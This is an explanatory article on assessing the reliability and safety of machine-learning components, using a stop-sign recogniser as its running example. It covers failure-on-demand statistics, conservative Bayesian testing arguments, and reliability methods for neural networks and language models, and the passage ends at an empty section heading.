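# Dependability of machine-learning systems and of their uncertainty estimates

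## What does it mean for a learned component to be dependable?

Dependability, in computing, is the ability of a system to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Engineers have long required it of telephone exchanges, aircraft controls and nuclear reactor protection systems. They must now also require it of learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data instead of from rules written by a programmer. A learned component will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list in advance every case in which it will be. Trust in it therefore has to rest on evidence about how often it fails and with what consequences. Some developers also attach an uncertainty estimate to each output, which is an estimate, made at run time, of the probability that the output is wrong. Trusting that estimate requires separate evidence that it is accurate.

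Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use a simple example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. A vehicle must stop at every intersection that has a stop sign, and a learned component decides whether a camera image contains one. If the component misses a stop sign, that is a safety-related failure, a wrong output that could lead to harm. The vehicle may still avoid harm if the component marks its output as doubtful, because the rest of the system can then slow the vehicle down or ask the driver to take over. The failure that matters is therefore a missed sign without a warning. Stopping for a sign that does not exist is also a mistake, but in this example it does not count as safety-related.

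### Faults, errors and failures

Most of the vocabulary for discussing the dependability of a learned component is older than the current use of machine learning. A joint committee of two engineering bodies began work on it in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets it out at length. The paper gives two definitions of dependability. The older one, quoted above, requires justification, so a system that works well without anyone having grounds to expect it is not dependable. Under the alternative definition, a system is dependable if it avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This definition can be applied to systems that sometimes fail, as all systems do in practice.

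Dependability covers several attributes. A system is available if it is ready to work when needed, and reliable if it keeps working correctly. It is safe if it does not cause catastrophic harm to its users or surroundings. It has integrity if nothing alters it improperly, and it is maintainable if engineers can repair and change it. These attributes can conflict. For example, a vehicle that never moves is very safe at stop signs but is unavailable for use.

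In the same taxonomy, trust is accepted dependence. The acceptance may be explicit, even part of a contract, or unthinking, or unwilling because there is no alternative. Avižienis and colleagues propose measuring trust by the extent to which a system lacks means of tolerating the failures of whatever it depends on. By that measure, there is less trust in the recogniser in a vehicle design that checks the camera against a map of known stop signs than in one without the map, regardless of what the designers believe about the recogniser.

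The taxonomy describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Suppose the training images for the stop-sign component included almost no signs half covered by snow. The resulting fault lies dormant in the fitted model until an image of such a sign activates it in January. Some of the network's intermediate values are then wrong, which is an error. The error propagates to the output, and the component fails by reporting no stop sign. This failure is an external fault for the vehicle's controller. It leads to a failure of the vehicle unless something stops it first, as a map or a second sensor might.

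The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter more for learned components than for ordinary programs. An engineer can often point to a faulty line in a conventional program, but identifying the fault in a learned component is usually a judgement about what somebody should have done differently. In the snow example, the fault could be the missing images, the choice of model or the fitted numbers. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists flaws in the algorithm, problems of model design and poor data, whether in training or in use, as possible sources.

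Deciding what counts as a failure also takes judgement. Reliability engineers often measure a program against its written specification, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) that, paradoxically, a program with vague requirements could then hardly fail. They instead define failure by the system's effect on its user. This definition suits the stop-sign component well because people can see that the car has driven through a stop sign without having a complete description of stop signs.

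### Reliability, safety and benchmark accuracy

Reliability is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes this standard definition from the American National Standards Institute. Safety concerns only the failures that can do unacceptable harm, so a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable.

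A stop-sign recogniser that gives the wrong output on very few images is reliable, but it is unsafe if each wrong output is a sign missed at a blind junction without a warning. A recogniser that mistakes red posters and shop fronts for stop signs several times a day, but has never missed a real sign, is unreliable yet safe if we assume that needless stops are harmless. On a real road, a needless stop in fast traffic might endanger the cars behind, so which failures are safety-related depends on the surrounding system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that where every failure is catastrophic, the distinction between reliability and safety makes no difference to the statistics.

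Accuracy on a benchmark is a narrower measure than dependability. It is the proportion of correct outputs on one fixed collection of data, which may not resemble what the component will meet in use. It also counts all errors equally, however serious they are. If one image in a hundred contains a stop sign, a component that always outputs "no stop sign" is 99 per cent accurate but misses every sign.

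### Why software that repeats its failures still has a failure probability

A trained recogniser with fixed parameters is usually deterministic, so if it misses a sign in one image, it will miss that sign every time it processes the same image. Reliability engineers call such failures systematic, in contrast to the random failures of hardware that wears out. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies, because "systematic" describes how a fault reveals itself, not the sequence of failures that a user experiences. That sequence depends on which inputs the recogniser receives.

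Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, traces the uncertainty to not knowing which inputs would make the program fail and not knowing for certain which inputs it will receive. The first is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more evidence can reduce. The second is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variation in the inputs and would remain even for someone who knew the program perfectly. The two terms also apply to single outputs. If an image is so blurred that no observer could tell a sign from a poster, the uncertainty about the right answer is aleatory. If the image is clear but shows a sign unlike any in the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic.

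Both sources appear in the quantity that engineers use for systems that act on request. Let *F* be the set of inputs on which the component fails. Let *P* be the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in use. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the component fails on one randomly chosen operational input:

pfd = the sum of *P*(*x*) over all inputs *x* in *F*.

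In the stop-sign example, the demands are the images that contain a stop sign, since only those can produce a missed one. The pfd depends on both *F*, which is fixed by the component, and *P*, which is fixed by the world. Suppose a recogniser misses one sign in ten in snow and one in 10,000 otherwise. If snow affects 1 per cent of the signs it encounters, its pfd is about 0.0011. If snow affects 20 per cent, the same software has a pfd of about 0.02, some eighteen times higher.

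Systems in continuous operation need a failure rate per unit of time instead. Littlewood and Strigini say that flight-control software in civil airliners is required to have a probability of catastrophic failure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A component's target depends on how much failure the rest of the system can tolerate, so protection systems, which act only when something else has gone wrong, often have much milder targets. Littlewood reports that the software-driven protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. When people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, a further analysis of the whole reactor's safety case found that 10⁻³ would be enough.

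### What changes when the component is learned

Very little of this reasoning depends on how the software was made, but three things change when it is learned. The most fundamental is probably the lack of a complete specification. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes automated vehicles as operating in an open context, an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. This leaves a "semantic gap" between the function people intend and the function they manage to specify. Traditional safety engineering assumes that specifications are correct and complete before operation begins. For the stop-sign component, labelled images replace much of the specification, and they cover only the situations that somebody photographed.

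The component's behaviour also depends on those data. Rueß and Burton add that the search procedures used in training are partly random and may leave a network with wrong outputs even on images from its own training set. They also note that small changes to an input can have effects that are hard to foresee. An engineer can learn a good deal about conventional software by reading the program, but much less about a network, because its behaviour depends on its fitted parameters.

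Developers must therefore expect faults to remain despite their best efforts. Kläs and colleagues observe that existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software, on the grounds that software fails systematically. The standards instead call for avoiding, removing and tolerating faults. Kläs and colleagues think learned components need probabilistic targets as well, because these components are likely to contain residual faults and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will become active. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of estimation fault forecasting.

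Others doubt that dependability can rest so heavily on forecasting. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that the classical approach requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is considered infeasible for machine learning. Their 2025 revision asks for "thorough" understanding, a slightly weaker requirement, and explains that understanding is needed because testing alone is insufficient where very high confidence is required. In a short paper from the same year, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they object to the shift of attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

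The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because much of it depends on how low the target failure rate is. Statistics can plausibly support a claimed pfd of 10⁻³ for one component among several, but not a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that rests on a neural network alone. Kläs and colleagues likewise expect the surrounding system to reduce the risk further, for instance by combining several sources of information. The objection still rules out treating a good test result as a substitute for system design.

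### The assurance case and two levels of trust

If dependability means justified trust, somebody has to write down the justification, usually as an assurance case. This is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a claim about a system holds. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the claim follows from the evidence and claims that support it, even when this means collecting more evidence. The top-level claim also has to state its limits. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), that claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

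For the stop-sign component, the top claim might be that, on public streets in Germany, the probability of missing a sign without a warning stays below a stated target. "Public streets in Germany" is the application scope, the conditions of use for which the developers specified and tested the component. Test results on images of German stop signs are evidence for the claim. The claim also depends on the assumptions that the vehicle stays in Germany and that people labelled the test images correctly, either of which may turn out false.

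The warning in the claim is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate that triggers it. The pfd is a single figure for all the component's work under a given profile, whereas an uncertainty estimate changes from image to image. It is low for a clean sign in daylight and should be high for one covered in snow. Many models already attach a score, called model confidence, to each output, but a score of 0.99 need not mean that the output is right 99 times in 100. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and establishing it requires evidence.

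Within the application scope, the probability of the failure that matters is a product:

P(missed sign without a warning) = P(missed sign) × P(no warning, given a missed sign).

The first factor concerns trust in the component, and the second concerns trust in its estimate of its own errors. A mediocre recogniser with excellent warnings can have the same product as an excellent recogniser with mediocre warnings. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a warning turns an unsignalled failure into a signalled one, which the rest of the system may be able to handle. They add that detecting mechanisms can fail in two ways, by not signalling a service failure or by raising a false alarm when service has not failed. The product does not include false alarms. A component that attached a warning to every image would make the car unusable, yet it would reduce the second factor to zero.

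A developer also cannot assume that the uncertainty estimate will be good where the recogniser is bad. If both come from the same network, one gap in the training data can degrade both. If Germany redesigned its stop signs, a network trained on the old design might miss the new one and give its wrong answer a high confidence score. Testing how well the estimate flags misses requires cases in which the component did miss a sign, and the better the recogniser, the fewer such cases a test will produce.

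## How much reliability can testing establish?

The most direct evidence about a component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) comes from running it on operational inputs and counting its failures. Assessors of safety-critical software usually want that count to be zero. A test with no failures makes high values of the pfd implausible, and the longer the test, the lower the values an assessor can rule out. It does not show that the pfd is zero, because a component that fails on average once in a thousand demands still has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred demands without failure.

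### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the stop-sign recogniser has a pfd of *p*, and a tester shows it *n* images of stop signs, drawn independently from the operational profile. The recogniser gets each image right with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the pfd were some value *b* or worse, the chance of a clean test would be at most (1 − *b*)ⁿ. The tester makes *n* large enough to push this chance down to a small value α. After a clean test, the tester can then claim with confidence 1 − α that the pfd is below *b*. Solving for *n* gives

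*n* = ln α / ln(1 − *b*), which is close to ln(1/α) / *b* when *b* is small.

To have 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below a bound *b*, the tester needs about 4.6/*b* demands without a failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives 4,602 demands for a bound of 0.001. A bound of 0.0001 takes ten times as many.

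The formula actually gives 4,603, and the difference of one demand comes from a different meaning of confidence. In classical statistics, 99 per cent confidence means that a component with a pfd worse than 0.001 would pass the test at most one time in a hundred. A Bayesian assessor instead describes beliefs about the pfd before the test by a prior distribution, and updates them with the results to obtain a posterior distribution. If the prior is uniform, spreading belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1, the posterior probability that the pfd exceeds *b* after *n* clean demands is (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹, so the prior has the same effect as one extra clean demand. The numbers hardly differ here, but only the Bayesian assessor can conclude that the pfd is probably below 0.001, and that conclusion depends on having a prior.

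Components that meet the claim often fail this test. A recogniser with a pfd of 0.0005, half the claimed limit, has only a 10 per cent chance of completing 4,602 demands without failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a pfd below one-fortieth of the limit.

After a failure, the developer may want to repair the fault and start counting demands again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Under a uniform prior, a reliability target that requires 4,602 demands if none fail requires 9,229 in total if one fails and 13,855 if two fail. This caution seems even more reasonable for a neural network, because retraining it to recognise one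 missed sign can change its output on any other image.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The test inputs must follow the operational profile. The recogniser described earlier, which misses one sign in ten in snow and one in 10,000 otherwise, has a 63 per cent chance of passing a test of 4,602 images taken in summer. In a region where snow affects a fifth of the signs, its pfd would be about 0.02, twenty times the bound the tester claimed.

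Bishop and colleagues also assume a perfect oracle, a judge (human or automatic) that reports a failure exactly when there is one. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the true bound doubles to 0.002. For images, the judge is usually the person who labelled them. Someone who cannot make out a snow-covered sign will label the image as having no sign, so the recogniser's miss is not counted. Such errors are dangerous because people and networks may find the same images difficult.

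Finally, the outcomes of different demands must be independent. A vehicle's camera photographs the same sign many times as it approaches. If 4,602 images come from only fifty approaches, and the images from each approach tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has closer to fifty independent demands. Fifty demands without a failure bound the pfd at about 0.09 with 99 per cent confidence.

If these assumptions were certain, the length of the test would be the only source of doubt, and its effect would be easy to calculate. Bishop and colleagues point out that real assessors also doubt the assumptions, and that the effect of this doubt is much harder to quantify.

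### Why a billion hours takes a billion hours

Testing can support a pfd of 0.001, but some systems need far more. For continuous operation, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive what an assessor can conclude from a failure-free period *t*₀ with no prior belief. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so the chance of surviving for a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). They represent ignorance by a prior that gives every positive rate equal weight. After the failure-free period, the posterior density of the rate is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further time *t* over this posterior gives

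P(no failure for a further time *t*) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another ten is about 99 per cent. The chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving another million is about one in a thousand. The chance is always one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so the median time to the next failure equals the time already survived. An assessor who wants a median of a billion hours therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic, but representing ignorance differently would not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between feasible and required testing.

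Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by classical methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a poor estimate.

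Butler and Finelli then examine two ways around the problem. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the falling failure rate as programmers find and repair bugs. They fitted such a model to data from six programs. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the most favourable program, the figure was about 45,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

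The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one version suggests that the input is hard and that another version may fail on it too. Two stop-sign recognisers, for example, would probably both have difficulty with snow.

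An experiment that found no coincident failures would not show that versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour and fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no coincident failures. An analyst who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

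High reliability is much easier to establish by testing when a system rarely has to act. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each could meet the same flight requirement after about 16 days of testing. They think this is little help for aircraft, whose control software handles ten or more inputs a second. The calculation does help explain why the successful examples of statistical testing tend to be protection systems, which rarely have to act. Running a recogniser on stored images is also fast, but somebody has to collect representative images and label them correctly.

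### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something before testing begins, such as how carefully the developers worked and how their earlier products performed. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge in the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how strong the prior would have to be to support a median time to failure of a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already give the system a 46 per cent chance of surviving a million hours, so the test adds almost nothing to what the assessor believed beforehand.

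Such a belief would need evidence, and a good record of past projects does not provide enough. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent. Even this figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones and somebody has established that each earlier product met its target. Mathematical proof can show that a program agrees with its specification, but not that the specification describes the world correctly. Proof is therefore of limited use for a stop-sign recogniser, which has no complete specification. Combining these kinds of evidence is better than relying on one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expect it to raise the level of reliability that can be demonstrated only slightly.

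They therefore suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not need ultra-high reliability from its software. When they wrote, British nuclear guidelines already followed this policy by barring assessors from assuming a pfd below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, however good the evidence.

### Sizewell B and the price of doubt

The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s shows how such a policy works. The reactor has two systems that can shut it down, a primary one based on software and a simpler secondary one built in hardware. As mentioned earlier, the software's target changed from a pfd of 10⁻⁴ to the milder 10⁻³. Bishop and colleagues explain that the milder target was enough partly because the hardware could support a stronger claim. (Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability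 Assessments*, attribute the 10⁻⁴ target to the secondary system instead.)

The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence, including the quality of the production process and extensive analysis of the program. The engineers ran a large, statistically representative test only after the reactor was licensed. The results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence. The claim was modest enough to test because of the plant's design.

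Bishop and colleagues recall reasoning from the discussions in which an assessor who was reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴ would claim only 10⁻³, then treat this cautious figure as if it were certain in the calculations for the whole plant. They ask when this is justified.

Suppose an assessor believes that the pfd is below *y*, with doubt *x*. In other words, the assessor gives probability 1 − *x* to the claim being true and says nothing more. The figure to use in planning is the probability that the component fails on the next demand, which is the average of the pfd over the assessor's beliefs. The worst case consistent with the stated belief puts the pfd at *y* if the claim is true, and at 1 if it is false, so that the component always fails. The average is then

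*y*(1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below 0.00001 has a doubt of 0.01. The formula then gives 0.0100099, so the planning value is about 0.01, a thousand times the claimed bound. To plan with 0.001 based on a claim of 0.0001, the assessor needs a doubt of no more than about 0.0009, or at least 99.91 per cent confidence. A more ambitious claim cannot make up for doubt, because the formula's result is never smaller than either the doubt or the claimed bound. The same holds when the claim concerns how often an uncertainty estimate is wrong.

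The bound is harsh because its worst case allows for a component that fails on every demand. Someone who has just seen 4,602 clean demands knows that this component does not. But if that person reports only "below 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence", anyone who relies on the report alone must plan for a pfd of about 0.011. The full posterior under a uniform prior gives an average pfd of about 0.0002. Most of the difference comes from information left out of the report.

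### Reasoning from partial beliefs

However, the full posterior depends on a complete prior, which few experts can honestly supply. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence justifies, often a single pair of *y* and *x*. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs. The method updates all of them on the test results and takes the least favourable answer.

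With one stated pair and a test without failures, the worst prior puts probability 1 − *x* on a pfd of exactly *y* and probability *x* on some worse value *z*. The clean test almost rules out a *z* close to 1, and a *z* close to *y* barely raises the probability of failure. The worst *z* is therefore the value in between that makes failure on the next demand most probable.

Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that a component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0005. The planning value is 0.010495 before any testing and falls to 0.000573 after only 50 demands without a failure. The untested value is so high because the component might be extremely bad if the claim is false. The 50 demands show only that, if the claim is false, the component is unlikely to be that bad. They could never establish a pfd of 0.0005 by themselves, so the 99 per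 cent confidence still has to come from somewhere else.

The planning value in this example never falls below 0.0005, however long testing continues, because the worst prior gives no probability to any lower pfd. It can fall further if the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find that probability easier to judge than a tiny but non-zero pfd, at least for a simple, formally checked program. This option is hardly available for a learned component, because its developers expect faults to remain.

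Salako and Muhammad show that choosing a complete prior for convenience can greatly understate how much testing is needed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a probability of about 0.99 that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior assigns to a very low, an intermediate and a high range of the probability of failure on demand. The worst prior that matches these three probabilities requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where the high range begins. For targets covering longer future runs, the requirement rises to nearly 52,000.

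The exact shape of the uniform prior accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the result, even though a uniform prior seems to assume almost nothing. Caution can also make a reliability target unreachable. If the assessor's stated beliefs are too coarse, no number of successes after one observed failure will be enough to show that the system meets the target.

### When test results may be correlated

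These calculations still treat the demands as independent. In their 2022 paper on the Sizewell problem, Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this as well, using a model with two unknowns, the pfd *p* and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals *p*, the demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes both come in clusters. If λ equals 1, the component either succeeds on every demand or fails on every demand. The probability of a test without failures is then 1 − *p* for any number of demands, so a component with a pfd slightly worse than 10⁻⁴ would pass a test of any length with a probability of almost 0.9999.

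Salako and Zhao apply the model to three assessors who differ in their prior confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Each assigns a 5 per cent probability to clustering and another 5 per cent to its opposite, a tendency for failures and successes to alternate. Under the usual calculation, all three move steadily closer to certainty as failure-free demands accumulate. Under the conservative calculation, their confidence rises in the same way at first, then peaks and falls towards zero. This happens because a very long failure-free record becomes improbable for any component that has faults and produces independent results, even a good one. It remains probable for a component whose pfd is slightly above 10⁻⁴ and whose results are either all successes or all failures. The possibility of alternation makes no noticeable difference.

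The falling curve shows the lowest confidence that the stated beliefs allow, so it does not imply that testing makes software worse or that assessors should stop early. It stays close to the ordinary curve for longer when the assessor starts with more confidence in the target. The fall also reflects a sensible suspicion, mentioned by Salako and Zhao, that a long record without observed failures may mean that the test inputs were too easy or that the judge was missing failures. More tests of the same kind cannot remove that suspicion, but an independent check of the inputs and labels might.

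In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao extend the analysis to software that may be free of faults. For a reactor protection system with a 70 per cent prior probability of having no faults, confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴ no longer collapses as failure-free tests accumulate, but rises towards a ceiling. The ceiling is roughly θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior probability of no faults and φ is the prior probability of clustering. If φ is 5 per cent, the ceiling is about 93 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, the assessor would have to reduce φ to below about 0.7 per cent. Assuming independence therefore does little harm when the evidence against clustering is very strong, but a doubt of a few per cent can rule out 99 per cent confidence, however many tests the software passes.

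They also consider autonomous vehicles. Because the software relies on machine learning, they do not expect it to be free of faults. The target is no more than one fatal event in 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the United States. Driving without any such event eventually undermines confidence that the vehicles meet this target, for the reason already given. A few failures can allow confidence to recover, because a component that has both failed and succeeded cannot be one that always fails or always succeeds. Each failure still adds greatly to the distance required, and failures in succession add more than isolated ones. If the assessor began with too strong a belief in clustering, no distance is enough.

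For the stop-sign recogniser, a tester can prevent much of this trouble by drawing each image at random from the full range of operation, provided the recogniser keeps no memory from one image to the next. Misses that cluster on the road will then not cluster in the test. The resulting bound applies to a single randomly chosen sign, not to the next hundred signs in a snowstorm, where one miss makes another more likely.

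## How are reliability claims made for neural networks and language models?

The calculations so far use only the number of demands in a test and the number of failures, so they are the same for a neural network as for a railway signal. Developers of neural networks can often collect more evidence, for example by slightly altering a labelled image thousands of times and counting how often the output becomes wrong. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using such robustness tests to justify an assessor's initial beliefs about the pfd, then updating those beliefs with operational data through conservative Bayesian inference. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate a pfd from the robustness tests themselves.

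### Dividing the inputs into cells

In the earlier snow example, the recogniser's pfd was an average of two failure rates, weighted by how often it meets each kind of weather. Dong and colleagues do the same with thousands of much smaller categories, called cells, each containing only inputs that are nearly identical. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next operational input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the component misclassifies an input from that cell, then

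pfd = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Any wrong label counts as a failure here, although an assessor could count only the safety-related ones. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on an artificial problem in which the classifier must give each point in a square one of two labels.

They first measure how close together points with different labels lie in the data, and use this to choose cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. In the example, the cells have sides of 0.004, so the square contains 62,500 of them.

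They then estimate how often inputs fall in each cell during operation. Since most cells contain no data, they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump over every observed point and adds the humps. They multiply the height of the resulting surface over a cell by the cell's area to get Opᵢ.

To estimate λᵢ, Dong and colleagues draw random points from the cell and count the misclassifications, which requires knowing the correct label. If the labelled data in the cell agree, they use that label. If the labels conflict, they cautiously set λᵢ to 1. If the cell is empty, they use the label the classifier outputs most often there. They then add up the products and combine the uncertainties of all the estimates into an upper bound.

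The estimated pfd is 0.0049, but the classifier's error rate on separate test points is 0.018. If those points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of the pfd, and the two figures should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness, but the treatment of empty cells probably explains much of it. If the classifier is consistently wrong in an empty cell, the method takes the wrong answer as the correct label and counts the cell as a success. Results on two further artificial datasets fit this explanation. With sparse data, the test error is 0.080 and the estimated pfd only 0.0083, while with dense data they are 0.0079 and 0.0052.

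The upper bound is doubtful too. Dong and colleagues report a 97.5 per cent bound of 0.004899, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives this result only if the number they list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.0088.

### From points to photographs

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each of which is a dimension of the input space. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody could test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each photograph into a few numbers that preserve its main features. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space and turn points from it back into images. They define a small region of altered versions around each image and test the robustness of a random selection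 of these regions. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is a weighted average of the results.

They compared networks trained in the ordinary way with networks trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to cause mistakes.

| Images | Training | Test error | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
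| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the colour photographs, adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated pfd by more than two-thirds. The robustness tests assume that every alteration in a region is equally likely, so which network is more reliable in use depends on whether operational images vary in that way. Changes caused by rain and fading light do not fit this assumption. Dong and colleagues accept that natural variations may follow other distributions and ask developers to justify the assumption in each safety case.

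Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. Adversarial training reduced its estimated misclassification rate. The other was a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its average precision, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. Average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.79 for stop signs and to 0.52 for one-way signs. They conclude that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy can make the component less reliable even if it becomes more robust.

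Several of the method's assumptions are hard to meet with images. Developers usually collect similar numbers of images for each kind of object, so their data do not follow the operational profile. This is perhaps the easiest problem to fix, because estimating the profile requires no labels and a vehicle can record images as it drives. Labelling the empty regions is harder. Dong and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the network does better than random guessing everywhere, since it may do worse in whole regions. They also concede that treating the cells' estimates as independent is hard to justify in practice. The version for images ignores errors in the estimated profile and in the robustness tests, and counts only the uncertainty from testing a sample of the regions. Those regions surround images that somebody collected, so if nobody photographed a snow-covered stop sign, the sample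 is unlikely to include one.

### Tasks instead of cells

Small regions with a single correct answer are even harder to define for text, because adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the answer. HIP-LLM, a method for language models by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, groups demands by subject instead. It estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. A task may consist of several prompts with one goal, such as writing a program.

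Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe two earlier methods that treated benchmark results as samples from a larger population. Miller, at Anthropic, calculated confidence intervals that account for related questions, and HiBayES used a Bayesian model with subjects at several levels. Neither method specified an operational profile or predicted runs of future tasks.

HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++. It treats domains as independent, so failures in coding do not change the assessor's beliefs about the model's reliability in law. But within a domain, results in one subdomain affect the estimates for the others, since a model that writes poor Python may well write poor C++. Sharing results this way helps most where a subdomain has few test results.

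Let θᵢⱼ be the probability that the model succeeds on a random task from subdomain *j* of domain *i*. The prior for θᵢⱼ has a mean μᵢ and a strength νᵢ, which all subdomains of the domain share. The larger νᵢ is, the more closely the subdomains cluster around the mean. The operational profile supplies the weights: Wᵢ is the share of all tasks that belong to domain *i*, and Ωᵢⱼ is the share of that domain's tasks that belong to subdomain *j*. The probability of success on the next task is then

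*p* = the sum of WᵢΩᵢⱼθᵢⱼ over all subdomains,

and the probability of completing the next *n* tasks without failure is *p*ⁿ.

The assessor is also uncertain about μᵢ and νᵢ, so these need priors of their own. HIP-LLM uses a set of priors instead of one. Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses. An assessor whose prior is equivalent to having already seen one head and three tails gives heads a probability of 4/14, or 0.29, on the next toss. One whose prior is equivalent to three heads and one tail gives it 6/14, or 0.43. An assessor who cannot choose between these priors can report the interval from 0.29 to 0.43, and this interval would narrow with more tosses. HIP-LLM likewise reports the lowest and highest results across its set. But all the priors in the set have the same mathematical form, so HIP-LLM is less cautious than conservative Bayesian inference.

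### What HIP-LLM found on four benchmarks

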